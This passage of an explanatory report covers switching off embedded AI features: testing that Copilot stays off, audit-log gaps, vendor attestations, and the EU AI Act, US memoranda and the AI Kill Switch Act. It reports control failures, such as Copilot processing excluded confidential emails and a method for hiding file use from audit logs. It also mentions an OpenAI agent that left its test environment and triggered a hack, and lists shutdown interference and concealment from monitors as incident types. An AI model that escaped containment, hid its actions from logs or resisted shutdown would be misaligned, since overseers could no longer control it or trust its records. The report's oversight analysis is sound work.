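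In a hypothetical case where the system had flagged 2 million emails and each took 30 seconds to check, reviewing the backlog would take about 16,700 hours, or more than nine people's work for a year. The firm could start with the emails that its approved list would also have flagged, then check a random sample of the others. But if reviewers checked 3,000 random emails and found no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or up to 2,000 violations among 2 million emails. The firm's lawyers would have to decide whether the sample was enough.

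Before turning off any feature that flags, grades or queues items for people, an administrator should count the unfinished items and assign them to someone. The administrator should also export the list of items first, in case staff can't open it once the feature is off.

### The order of removal

When there is time to plan, the safest order is to deal with the dependencies while the AI is still on. The company with the lead score could proceed as follows:

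1. **Map the dependencies.** Start from the inventory, search for every field the AI writes to, read the access logs and ask staff what they use. The Defense Department ordered its contractors to do a version of this by reporting how far they relied on Anthropic's products. Each dependency needs a named person who will deal with it.
2. **Replace the outputs.** Write the new sorting rule and run it alongside the score for a month without acting on its results. Where the two disagree, a salesperson can look at some of the leads and judge which was right. Staff who will take over a task should practise it now.
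3. **Turn the AI off for a small group.** If the score has only one switch for the whole company, the administrator can leave it on and apply the new rule to a random 10% of leads. That is 1,200 leads a month, of which about 180 should reach the fast queue.
4. **Observe.** Wait for at least one full cycle of the business, including the month-end reports, and decide in advance what result would make the company stop. Ask the people in the group how they are managing, too. They may be getting scores from a colleague who still has them, which would hide a dependency.
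5. **Extend the change** to the other groups, one at a time. Leave shared settings and components until last, since they can affect everyone at once. Delete the score field only when the logs show that nothing reads it any more, and keep a copy of the old rules in case the company has to go back.

Testing with a small group won't reveal every problem. For example, an overnight report that reads everyone's scores may fail only when most of them are blank. The administrator can check for this by running the report in a test system with all the scores removed.

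In an emergency, or under an order like the one in February, the administrator may have to turn off the AI first. The administrator should then immediately change any rule that reads a blank as a number, so that it sends items with blanks to a person. Next, staff should pause any rule that automatically deletes, rejects or pays something, and keep it paused until they have checked it. Reports can wait, as long as someone warns their readers that the figures may be wrong.

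## Checking that a feature is off and stays off

After turning off an AI feature, an administrator has to check that it has really stopped, because the settings page shows what the administrator chose, not what the software does. In four documented cases between mid-2025 and early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot stayed available or kept reading data after administrators used a control they could reasonably expect to stop it. The causes were an error in what Outlook displayed, a policy that Microsoft didn't enforce everywhere, a change in what a setting covered, and a rule about confidential data that Copilot didn't follow. Simple tests would have caught all four problems, but administrators would have needed more than one.

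Microsoft 365 has many administrators, and they write about its faults more than customers of most business software do, so these cases don't show that Microsoft's switches are worse than its competitors'.

### Display error: Copilot Chat in classic Outlook

In mid-2025, administrators at US government bodies removed Copilot licences from users and found that Copilot Chat still appeared in classic Outlook, the older Windows version of the email program. Blocking the Copilot app in the admin center didn't remove it either. Microsoft's *Classic Outlook Copilot Chat appears available for GCC-M users* (2025) confirms both problems for GCC-M, an edition of Microsoft 365 for US government customers.

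Microsoft's fix made the icon follow the administrator's settings, which suggests a display error, but Chat may still have answered people whose organisation's policy allowed web search. Microsoft said that Chat still obeyed that policy, and that people might get an error message if they tried to use Chat where the policy forbade web search.

A tester could have checked for this by signing in to classic Outlook with an account that had just lost its licence, clicking the icon if it was there, and asking a harmless question. An answer would mean the block had failed, while an error might mean only the icon was left. A test in another version of Outlook could have missed the problem, since Microsoft described it only in classic Outlook.

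An administrator who read "fixed" on Microsoft's page and tested at once could still have found the icon. The page had that status when it was last updated on 3 July 2025, but Microsoft expected to release the new version of Outlook on 8 July and to finish a related server change by 11 July. The tester should compare the computer's build number with Microsoft's list of builds that contain the fix.

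### Incomplete enforcement: agents that stayed available

In August 2025, Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* reported that Copilot was not applying a policy named *NoUsersCanAccessAgent*, which is meant to stop users from accessing certain agents. Users could still install some of them, including ExpenseTrackerBot and HRQueryAgent. Administrators had to block each agent separately with PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, and this is slow and error-prone in a large organisation.

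The evidence here is weaker than for the Outlook problem. Digital Watch doesn't name the administrators or quote Microsoft. *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents*, a notice from the Nigerian government computer security team NCC-CSIRT, credits the website Cybersecurity News and links the problem to 107 agents that Microsoft released in May.

Joshua Berkowitz's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Flaw*, which summarises a report by the website GBHackers, describes the same flaw or a related one. In this account, Microsoft's software applied the administrator's rules to requests from management tools but not to requests through Microsoft Graph. Berkowitz adds that Microsoft had fixed the flaw by August and notified its customers, but doesn't quote the notice. Digital Watch still described the manual workaround as necessary in late August, so the fix may have been very recent,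 or the reports may concern two different flaws.

If Berkowitz's explanation is right, one route to the agents lacked a check that another had, and nobody could have discovered that by looking at the admin center. To find it, a tester would have had to sign in as an ordinary employee, try to install and use the agents, and then request the list of agents through Graph with the same credentials.

Testing only a few agents would probably not have been enough. Suppose that 2 of 107 agents escape the policy and a tester tries 10 at random. The chance of missing both is:

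(97 × 96) / (107 × 106) ≈ 0.82

A tester who can't try all 107 agents should start with those that can send messages, change records or read sensitive files. Scripts would make the full check quicker, but according to michev.info's *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365*, managing agents with scripts still requires an unsupported beta interface and an additional licence.

In October 2025, Microsoft announced in *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System* (2025) that administrators could now block individual SharePoint agents, but only in Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested the block only in Chat would have seen it work, even though the agent was still available in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams.

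### Changed scope: Researcher and Analyst

Researcher and Analyst are Microsoft's agents for research and data analysis, included with the paid Copilot licence. On 12 November 2025, Microsoft announced in *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* that both would remain available to everyone with that licence, even where an administrator had turned agents off. The change began on 15 December.

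Microsoft said it made the change because the two agents belong to the "core default experience" of Copilot Chat and because of customer feedback, which it didn't describe. Some customers may have wanted to block agents from other developers without losing Microsoft's. But an administrator who had chosen "No users" presumably meant to block every agent, and that setting kept its name while applying to fewer of them.

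For users without access to agents, Researcher and Analyst no longer appeared in Chat's left-hand menu or when they typed "@" to call an agent, but both were still available through Chat's tools. A tester who checked only the menu would have concluded that both agents were off.

Administrators could still block the two agents individually in the agent inventory, a separate control that Microsoft said would work as before. They could find out that they needed to do this only by reading the notice or by repeating their test after 15 December with the tools included. An organisation could have passed the test in November and failed it in January even though its staff had changed nothing.

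Release notices help testers decide when to repeat a test, but they don't always make the consequences clear. Microsoft's notice about Researcher and Analyst listed no compliance considerations. In August 2026, Microsoft announced that two older controls would stop restricting Copilot Chat on phones and told administrators they didn't need to do anything. The rollout itself required no action, but an organisation that relied on either control would have had to find another one.

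Another administrator can also bring features back, for example with a Microsoft rule that installs selected Microsoft agents for all users at once. Comparing the visible settings with last month's may not reveal every change. Topedia's *Restricting Vision in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) found that the setting for Copilot Vision, which covers the user's screen and camera, changes policy values that administrators can't see. Topedia also advised against using a new option for limiting Vision to selected groups, because Microsoft had misconfigured it.

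### Ignored data exclusion: confidential emails

An organisation can leave Copilot on but use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to keep it from processing emails and files with a chosen sensitivity label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential despite such a policy.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in an advisory dated 3 February, blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, and Microsoft expected to finish rolling it out by its next update on 24 February. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (2026) reported on 19 February that Microsoft hadn't disclosed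 how many customers were affected.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the bug gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The spokesperson said Microsoft's access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content.

The point about access is fair, since the users had written the emails themselves. But customers had set up the policy to stop Copilot from processing those emails, not to stop employees from reading them. The data protection policies were intact in that nobody had changed them, but Copilot processed the emails anyway.

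Office 365 IT Pros tested the exclusion by sending a message labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asking Copilot Chat to search for information about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft's fix had already reached the author's tenant, so the reply shows what a working exclusion looks like. In January the same test would probably have exposed the fault, because Outlook normally saves a copy of every sent message in Sent Items. The author wondered why Microsoft hadn't run such an easy test before release.

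Testers also need to know what a label is supposed to do. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Willing, a label can exclude content from Copilot in certain Office programs but leave it available in Teams and Copilot Chat. A tester who gets a labelled file's contents from Copilot in Teams may therefore have found a documented limit rather than a bug, but Copilot has still read a file that the organisation may want to keep from all AI.

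### A test procedure

The following procedure is for Copilot, but most of it works for any assistant:

1. Write down what "off" should mean for this feature, such as no button, no answers or no access to certain files. Then wait for the longest delay that the vendor gives for the setting. A test that starts too early will fail for the wrong reason.
2. Use ordinary accounts. Administrators often have additional rights and licences, so a test from an administrator's account says little about anyone else's. Include an account for each licence type, one that recently lost a paid licence, and one that belongs to two groups with different settings.
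3. List every entry point. Microsoft publishes a list of the places from which its audit log records Copilot use, and it makes a good checklist. It has 38 entries, including Forms, Planner, Whiteboard and the answers in Microsoft 365 search. The entry "Outlook" covers the desktop, web and phone versions, so the tester has to list those separately.
4. Create marked test documents. Each needs its own invented phrase, so that an answer containing the phrase shows which document Copilot read. Put labelled messages in the inbox, Sent Items, Drafts and any folders with their own rules, and put labelled files in SharePoint and OneDrive.
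5. Add a control. Write one unlabelled document and ask about it from an account that still has Copilot. If Copilot can't find that document either, the search index may not have caught up, and the failure to find the others proves nothing.
6. Try the feature with each account at each entry point. Record whether there is a button and whether using it brings an answer or an error. Ask about the marked documents without attaching or opening them, then try again with one open, because some controls stop only the search.
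7. Look up the attempts in the audit log, including those that seemed to fail.
8. Repeat the test after each relevant release, licence change or reorganisation of groups, and at regular intervals in case nobody noticed the change. Keep the dated results.

Testing with invented documents also avoids creating records of Copilot opening real client files. An earlier Office 365 IT Pros post passed on a warning from the law firm Redgrave that such a record could lead to a demand for the file in a lawsuit.

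Scores and agents need different tests. For a predictive score, the tester can create a new record (old ones may keep their last score), wait at least one full scoring cycle and check whether the record gets a score. For an agent, the tester can set off its usual trigger with a harmless record, such as a support request from an invented customer, and check the change history for anything the agent did.

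### What audit logs can miss

According to Microsoft, each audit log record of a Copilot interaction shows who used Copilot, when and where. It can also list the files and emails that Copilot read, their sensitivity labels, any policy that blocked access, and the model's name and provider. The log could therefore show that Copilot had read a confidential email even if its answer didn't mention the email.

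These records have sometimes been incomplete. In August 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, described a way to make Copilot use a file without the file's name appearing in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the problem but told Korman it wouldn't notify customers, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test of the fix. The author asked Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record listed the files that Copilot had reviewed, as did the copy of the conversation that Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox. Administrators can also get these conversations through a Graph interface called *aiInteractionHistory*. If one of these sources shows an interaction that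 another lacks, the records have a gap.

Many organisations copy audit records into a separate security system and search them there. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot's records will be missing from this copy, without any error, if the organisation isn't subscribed to the *Audit.General* feed. The security team would then see no Copilot activity, just as if Copilot were off.

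The control account from the test procedure can prevent this mistake. If the log shows its permitted use of Copilot but not the other accounts' attempts, that is evidence that the feature is off for them. If the control account's use is missing too, the fault is in the logging.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an organisation has 3 licence types and 12 entry points, or 36 combinations. A tester tries each combination 8 times, 288 trials in total, and the AI never answers. The AI could still answer occasionally, and the tester may want to know how often.

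If every trial is independent and has the same probability *p* of failing, the probability of 288 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^288. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^288 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/288) ≈ 0.0103

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer, 3/288 ≈ 0.0104, and is easier to remember.

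This calculation assumes that all 36 combinations fail equally often, but real faults tend to be local. The Outlook problem affected one version of one program, and the confidential emails leaked from two folders. For a single combination, only its own 8 trials count:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

One combination could let the AI through about 31% of the time, and the tester would still have a 5% chance of seeing 8 passes. This 31% bound applies only to a single combination chosen in advance. To be 95% confident about all 36 at once, the tester can replace 0.05 with 0.05/36, which raises the bound to about 56%.

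More trials lower the bound slowly:

| Trials per combination, all passed | 95% upper bound for one combination | Trials for all 36 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 36 |
| 8 | 31% | 288 |
| 30 | About 10% | 1,080 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,764 |

Running 10,764 trials by hand is impractical, and most faults don't require it. If a program lacks a check, the AI will answer every time, so a single trial will reveal the fault. Adding combinations, such as another folder or an older version of the app, is therefore usually better than repeating the ones already on the list.

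Repeating a test helps catch faults that come and go, such as when one of several servers holds an old copy of the setting. If a combination fails one time in five, eight independent trials have an 83% chance of catching it. But eight clicks in the same minute are not independent, because the app may use the same stored setting for all of them. The tester should spread the trials over several days and, if possible, several accounts and devices.

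### Why network logs can't show that the AI is off

An organisation's network logs may not reveal the use of AI features in a cloud service, because they cover only the connection between the employee's device and the vendor. They show when a laptop contacted Microsoft, at which address, and how much data it exchanged. The connection is encrypted, so an ordinary log doesn't contain the request, and the address may not be enough to identify AI traffic if employees also use it to read their email.

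Inference runs on the vendor's infrastructure. Microsoft states that agents use Copilot's infrastructure, model and orchestrator, and that the organisation's data stays within the Microsoft 365 service boundary. Traffic inside that boundary does not cross the customer's network.

When a vendor forwards a request to another company, that transfer also bypasses the customer's firewall. it-daily's *Microsoft AI Updates Every Week* reports that Anthropic, as Microsoft's subprocessor, was still processing data in the United States. If a customer in Munich had enabled Anthropic's models, its emails could travel from Microsoft to Anthropic without passing through its firewall.

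Organisations that decrypt their employees' traffic to inspect it might be able to read an employee's request and Copilot's reply, but they would still miss background jobs. A vendor that already stores a customer's mail can run a model on it even when every laptop in the organisation is switched off.

Network logs are more useful when a program on the customer's own server calls a model provider directly, or when employees open ChatGPT in a browser. In those cases, the customer can follow Robert Kirk's advice and look for inference traffic leaving its systems. Such traffic is good evidence that an AI is running, but its absence doesn't show that a cloud feature is off.

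### What a vendor's attestation can add

An attestation, a formal written statement from the vendor, may be the best available evidence for the part of the path that the customer can't observe. An audit clause in the contract can require the vendor to provide one.

Unlike the customer, the vendor can count the model calls made for one tenant, including those from background jobs, and look back over months before the customer started testing. If the vendor says only that "the feature was disabled from March to May", it may mean only that someone looked up the setting. A statement that the vendor's records show no model calls for that tenant and feature between 1 March and 31 May is much more useful. The vendor should also name the model providers the statement covers and explain how it checked.

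The customer still has to take the vendor's word for this. An outside auditor can examine the vendor's records, but may rely on the vendor to provide all of them.

The vendor can also be mistaken. Customers reported the problem with confidential emails on 21 January 2026, 13 days before the date of Microsoft's advisory. If a customer had asked Microsoft on 22 January to confirm that Copilot was excluding its confidential emails, Microsoft might have done so in good faith and been wrong. A test with one email labelled confidential would have been better evidence than a signed confirmation.

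An attestation also goes out of date quickly. One about Copilot agents signed in November 2025 could have been accurate then but misleading by January, because Researcher and Analyst had become available again. The customer can ask for a new attestation after each major release, and for the vendor to be obliged to correct an old one if it later finds an error.

### The European Parliament's decision

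An organisation that can't find out what a feature does with its data may turn the feature off in the meantime, as the European Parliament did in February 2026.

On Monday 16 February, the European Parliament told its members by email that it had disabled "built-in artificial intelligence features" on their work tablets. Slashdot's *EU Parliament Blocks AI Features Over Cyber, Privacy Fears* reproduces part of Politico's report on the email. The Parliament's technical support desk said that some of the features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself. Staff were still assessing how much data the service providers received. Until they knew, the Parliament wrote, "it is considered safer to keep such features disabled".

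According to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026), the decision also covered smartphones, but not everyday apps such as email and calendars. The Parliament declined to identify the operating systems or manufacturers, citing the sensitivity of cybersecurity matters. Withholding these details may have made attacks slightly harder, but it also kept outsiders from checking whether the features were off.

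It is practical to keep writing aids off until the facts are clear, because people can do without them for a few months. This would be much harder in a dispatch centre that had come to depend on its AI.

The decision applied to the institution's devices, but the Parliament also warned members about AI on their personal phones and tablets, particularly tools that scan work emails or documents. People still used AI for parliamentary work. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,100 people, roughly 20% of the staff, were using AI every day by July. Several committee chairs had complained that members and assistants relied on it to draft amendments, some of which referred to laws that don't exist.

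By then the Parliament was testing its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, with models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, and hoped to keep members from pasting draft laws into public chatbots. A technician checking the work tablets that month could have confirmed that every built-in AI feature was off and still missed a chatbot open in the browser.

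## What laws require of an off switch

As of December 2026, the law does little to help most organisations turn off an AI feature. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch, but the relevant articles don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Two US memoranda bind only federal agencies, and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, had not passed by late November.

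| Instrument | Who has the duty | What it covers | Does it reach a single feature? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The company that markets the AI system, usually the vendor | High-risk AI systems | Yes, if the feature is a high-risk system in its own right | Law, but not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system | High-risk AI systems | Yes, on the same condition | Law, but not yet applicable |
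| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | "High-impact" uses of AI | Yes, if that use is high-impact | Issued April 2025; confirm that it is still current |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | AI that agencies buy, except common commercial products | It deals with notice of new features, not a switch | Issued April 2025; confirm that it is still current |
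| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless an organisation adopts it | Any AI system | If the organisation applies it that way | Voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI developers and system builders | AI that took more than $100 million of computing to develop | Possibly, but the customer gets no switch | Bill |

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that markets an AI system under its own name, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one. The provider of an embedded AI feature is therefore normally the software vendor, even if the feature runs on another company's model.

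Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This isn't quite a right to a switch on the settings page, because the provider can either build the oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the customer to carry out. The measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor might argue that instructions for withdrawing a licence are enough. The article doesn't prevent the vendor from turning the feature on by default.

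The requirement of a safe state could matter as much as the stop button. In the earlier example, when the sales score went blank, every new lead went to the slow queue. If a hiring system treated a missing grade the same way, pressing "stop" would send every new applicant to the bottom of the list, which would not be safe for them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that deploys an AI system to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also tell the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the Act) without undue delay.

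The article requires suspending *use* but doesn't specify that inference has to stop. An employer whose recruiters stopped looking at the grades might comply even if the vendor's servers kept grading. That argument would be weak if an automatic rule still used the grades.

### Why a hiring score counts and an email summary usually doesn't

Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, which include those with a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. The recruitment entry, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers AI intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The applicant grading in HiredScore and Dayforce seems to fit that description.

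In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters make the final decision and can override it, because its scores are a primary input to that decision.

The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews or acknowledges applications. Software that ranks candidates is unlikely to be exempt because it normally involves profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

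Summarising email isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises that general office AI tools are usually not high-risk, even when managers use them in connection with hiring and firing, but warns that some cases are unclear. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. A company that set up Copilot to rank job applicants might therefore have to supply the stop button itself.

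The Commission treats a scheduler as high-risk if it assigns shifts based on workers' punctuality and ratings. Annex III also lists AI that classifies emergency calls or prioritizes ambulance dispatch, so some dispatch software will need a way to stop its AI. The annex has no separate entry for sales lead scoring.

The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for comment in May, so its interpretation could still change. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft applies the employment rules to freelancers and platform workers as well as employees.

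The Act regulates AI systems rather than individual features, which creates a harder problem for customers. If a vendor treats its candidate ranking as a separate AI system, Article 14 requires a way to stop that ranking. But a vendor that treats the whole recruiting suite as one system might argue that a single stop for everything is enough, and few employers could do without the whole suite.

### When the EU duties begin

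The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including recruiting software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The main reason was that companies lacked technical standards to follow. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

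Many existing features may stay outside the rules even after the new dates. If a system is on the market before the rules begin to apply, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. One lawful sale or installation before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

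This exemption is easier to apply to a machine than to cloud software, which vendors update constantly. Replacing the model in a tool that ranks job candidates looks like a significant change if the new model scores them differently, but the vendor would have an obvious reason to disagree. An employer could be using such a tool in 2028 without knowing whether Article 26 applies to it.

### Example: a candidate ranking that nobody ordered

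Suppose a Dutch employer discovers on 10 January 2028 that its recruiting software has been ranking applicants since 3 December 2027, when the vendor released the feature in an update. The rules had begun to apply by then, so the exemption for older systems doesn't cover the feature. The employer has had 400 applicants for five jobs, and its recruiters have invited the top 20 for each.

The Act doesn't require the employer to turn off a ranking just because it was on by default. But the employer should have told applicants that it was using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Before ranking employees who applied for internal vacancies, it should also have informed them and the workers' representatives. The employer hasn't assigned a trained person to oversee the ranking either. The simplest way to avoid further breaches is to turn the ranking off until the employer has dealt with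 these.

The employer should then take the following steps:

1. Check the results for signs of harm. If older applicants rank below younger ones with similar experience, for example, the employer probably has reason to suspect a risk to their fundamental rights. It then has to suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority. If it finds a serious incident, it has to tell the vendor immediately, then the authority.
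2. Keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A longer period may be wise, given that the court in Mobley v. Workday looked back almost five years, but data protection law limits how long an employer can keep applicants' data.
3. Have a person read the 300 applications that didn't make the top 20. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. Article 26 doesn't ask for this review, but without it the ranking would go on deciding who gets an interview after the employer had turned it off.

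To do all this, the employer needs the vendor to provide the instructions for use and a way to stop the ranking without disabling the rest of the recruiting software. It also needs any logs the vendor holds, a list of the people ranked, and an explanation of what happens to existing ranks and the rules that use them. It should ask for written confirmation of when the ranking first went on the market and how its design has changed since, because Article 26 may not apply if the system is old enough.

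If the employer had found the same ranking in December 2026, Article 26 would not yet have required any of this. The employer would still have been subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires it to tell applicants how it uses their data and normally prohibits it from letting software reject them without any human involvement. National law may go further, because the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

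The GDPR also offers something close to an off switch. A vendor that handles personal data on an employer's behalf may do so only on the employer's documented instructions, so the employer can tell the vendor in writing to stop ranking applicants. However, contracts often treat the product's settings as the customer's instructions. If no setting controls the ranking, the employer may have to argue about what it instructed the vendor to do.

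### What US federal agencies have to do

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and another on how they buy it (M-25-22).

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. Agencies had a year to adopt them. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency has to stop it safely, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. A score that largely determined whom an agency interviewed would probably be high-impact, but an email summary usually wouldn't.

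M-25-21 places the duty to stop on the agency. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, it doesn't directly require the vendor to supply a way to stop, so the agency has to obtain one through its contract.

M-25-22 tells agencies to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features to systems under contract. Most private customers get such notice only if they negotiate for it. But the memorandum excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. It may therefore not cover an assistant added to an agency's word processor, although administrators find such additions hard to track.

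In December 2025, OMB added requirements for large language models in memorandum M-26-04, which did not replace the two earlier memoranda. OMB can replace any of the three without a vote in Congress, so agencies and their suppliers should check its current list before relying on one.

NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation. Its Manage 2.4 provision calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. It doesn't specify how fast a system should stop or who should be able to stop it. The framework is most useful to customers during procurement, when they can ask a vendor that advertises its use of the framework to demonstrate how it meets Manage 2.4 for a specific feature.

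### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents went rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

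A bill introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a requirement that companies with AI systems be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". The bill's text is a little weaker on throttling, or slowing a system down, because the department would only have to *consider* requiring it as part of a graduated set of measures. Those measures also include disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

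The department could respond to a "covered incident" by ordering a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, an AI concealing its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

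That last category has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it might cover an attack like the one on the pricing agent in ServiceNow's demonstration, if it happened at a real company. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI incident began in an internal evaluation. But the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which OpenAI's model had left. The incident would therefore probably count, though a company could contest it.

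A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

### Why the bill gives customers no switch

The bill applies only to companies that operate a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others. A company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. Developing the AI must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. A lead-scoring model trained on one customer's contacts would take far less.

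Some vendors of business software could meet both thresholds. At $30 per user per month, the Copilot licence price used earlier, a vendor would reach $500 million with about 1.4 million paid users. It's less clear how to count an AI feature that comes free with other software, since the vendor may record no revenue from it. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

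An ordinary employer that uses Copilot doesn't sell it, so it would have no duties under the bill. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, interprets the bill as aimed at the developers of the most powerful models and the first companies to build systems on them. She points out that everyday users don't have the technical access to build the controls it requires.

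The bill wouldn't give customers any powers either. The AI company and the department could suspend a customer's account, but a customer couldn't use the bill to make a vendor turn off a feature. If the department ordered a shutdown, the AI company would have to notify customers as far as practicable, and only the company could ask for reconsideration.

### Cost, disruption and the sponsors' case

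Bhargava expects some opposition to the controls because they would be "costly and burdensome" to build and existing systems may lack them. The burden would vary widely. A company that runs a model on its own servers can presumably already stop it from answering requests. Turning off one capability while leaving the others on is harder, and a company may be unable to stop copies on customers' machines, as Anthropic was with the copies of Claude on US defence systems.

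Shutdowns can also disrupt businesses that have done nothing wrong. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The kill switch bill would require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but it wouldn't guarantee customers time to prepare.

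The June suspension also supports the sponsors' case for graduated controls. The government had asked for a narrow restriction, but Anthropic had no reliable way to apply one, so it became a complete stop. A company that could throttle a model or suspend selected accounts would have more options.

Lieu mainly argues that powerful AI can behave dangerously or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority to shut it down. Moran said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that AI should keep advancing, but that people must remain able to control it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can actually shut them down. The EU's Article 14 doesn't provide that guarantee, because it covers systems with a high-risk purpose, however powerful the model, and isn't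 yet in application.

On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted the bill passed in the lame-duck session after the election. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

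## What partial off switches mean for oversight across many organisations

Most off switches in business software work for one organisation at a time. An administrator turns a feature off in one tenant, tests that it is off and keeps the evidence. But a vendor supplies the same feature to thousands of customers, so when it develops a fault, thousands of administrators have to hear about it and act separately.

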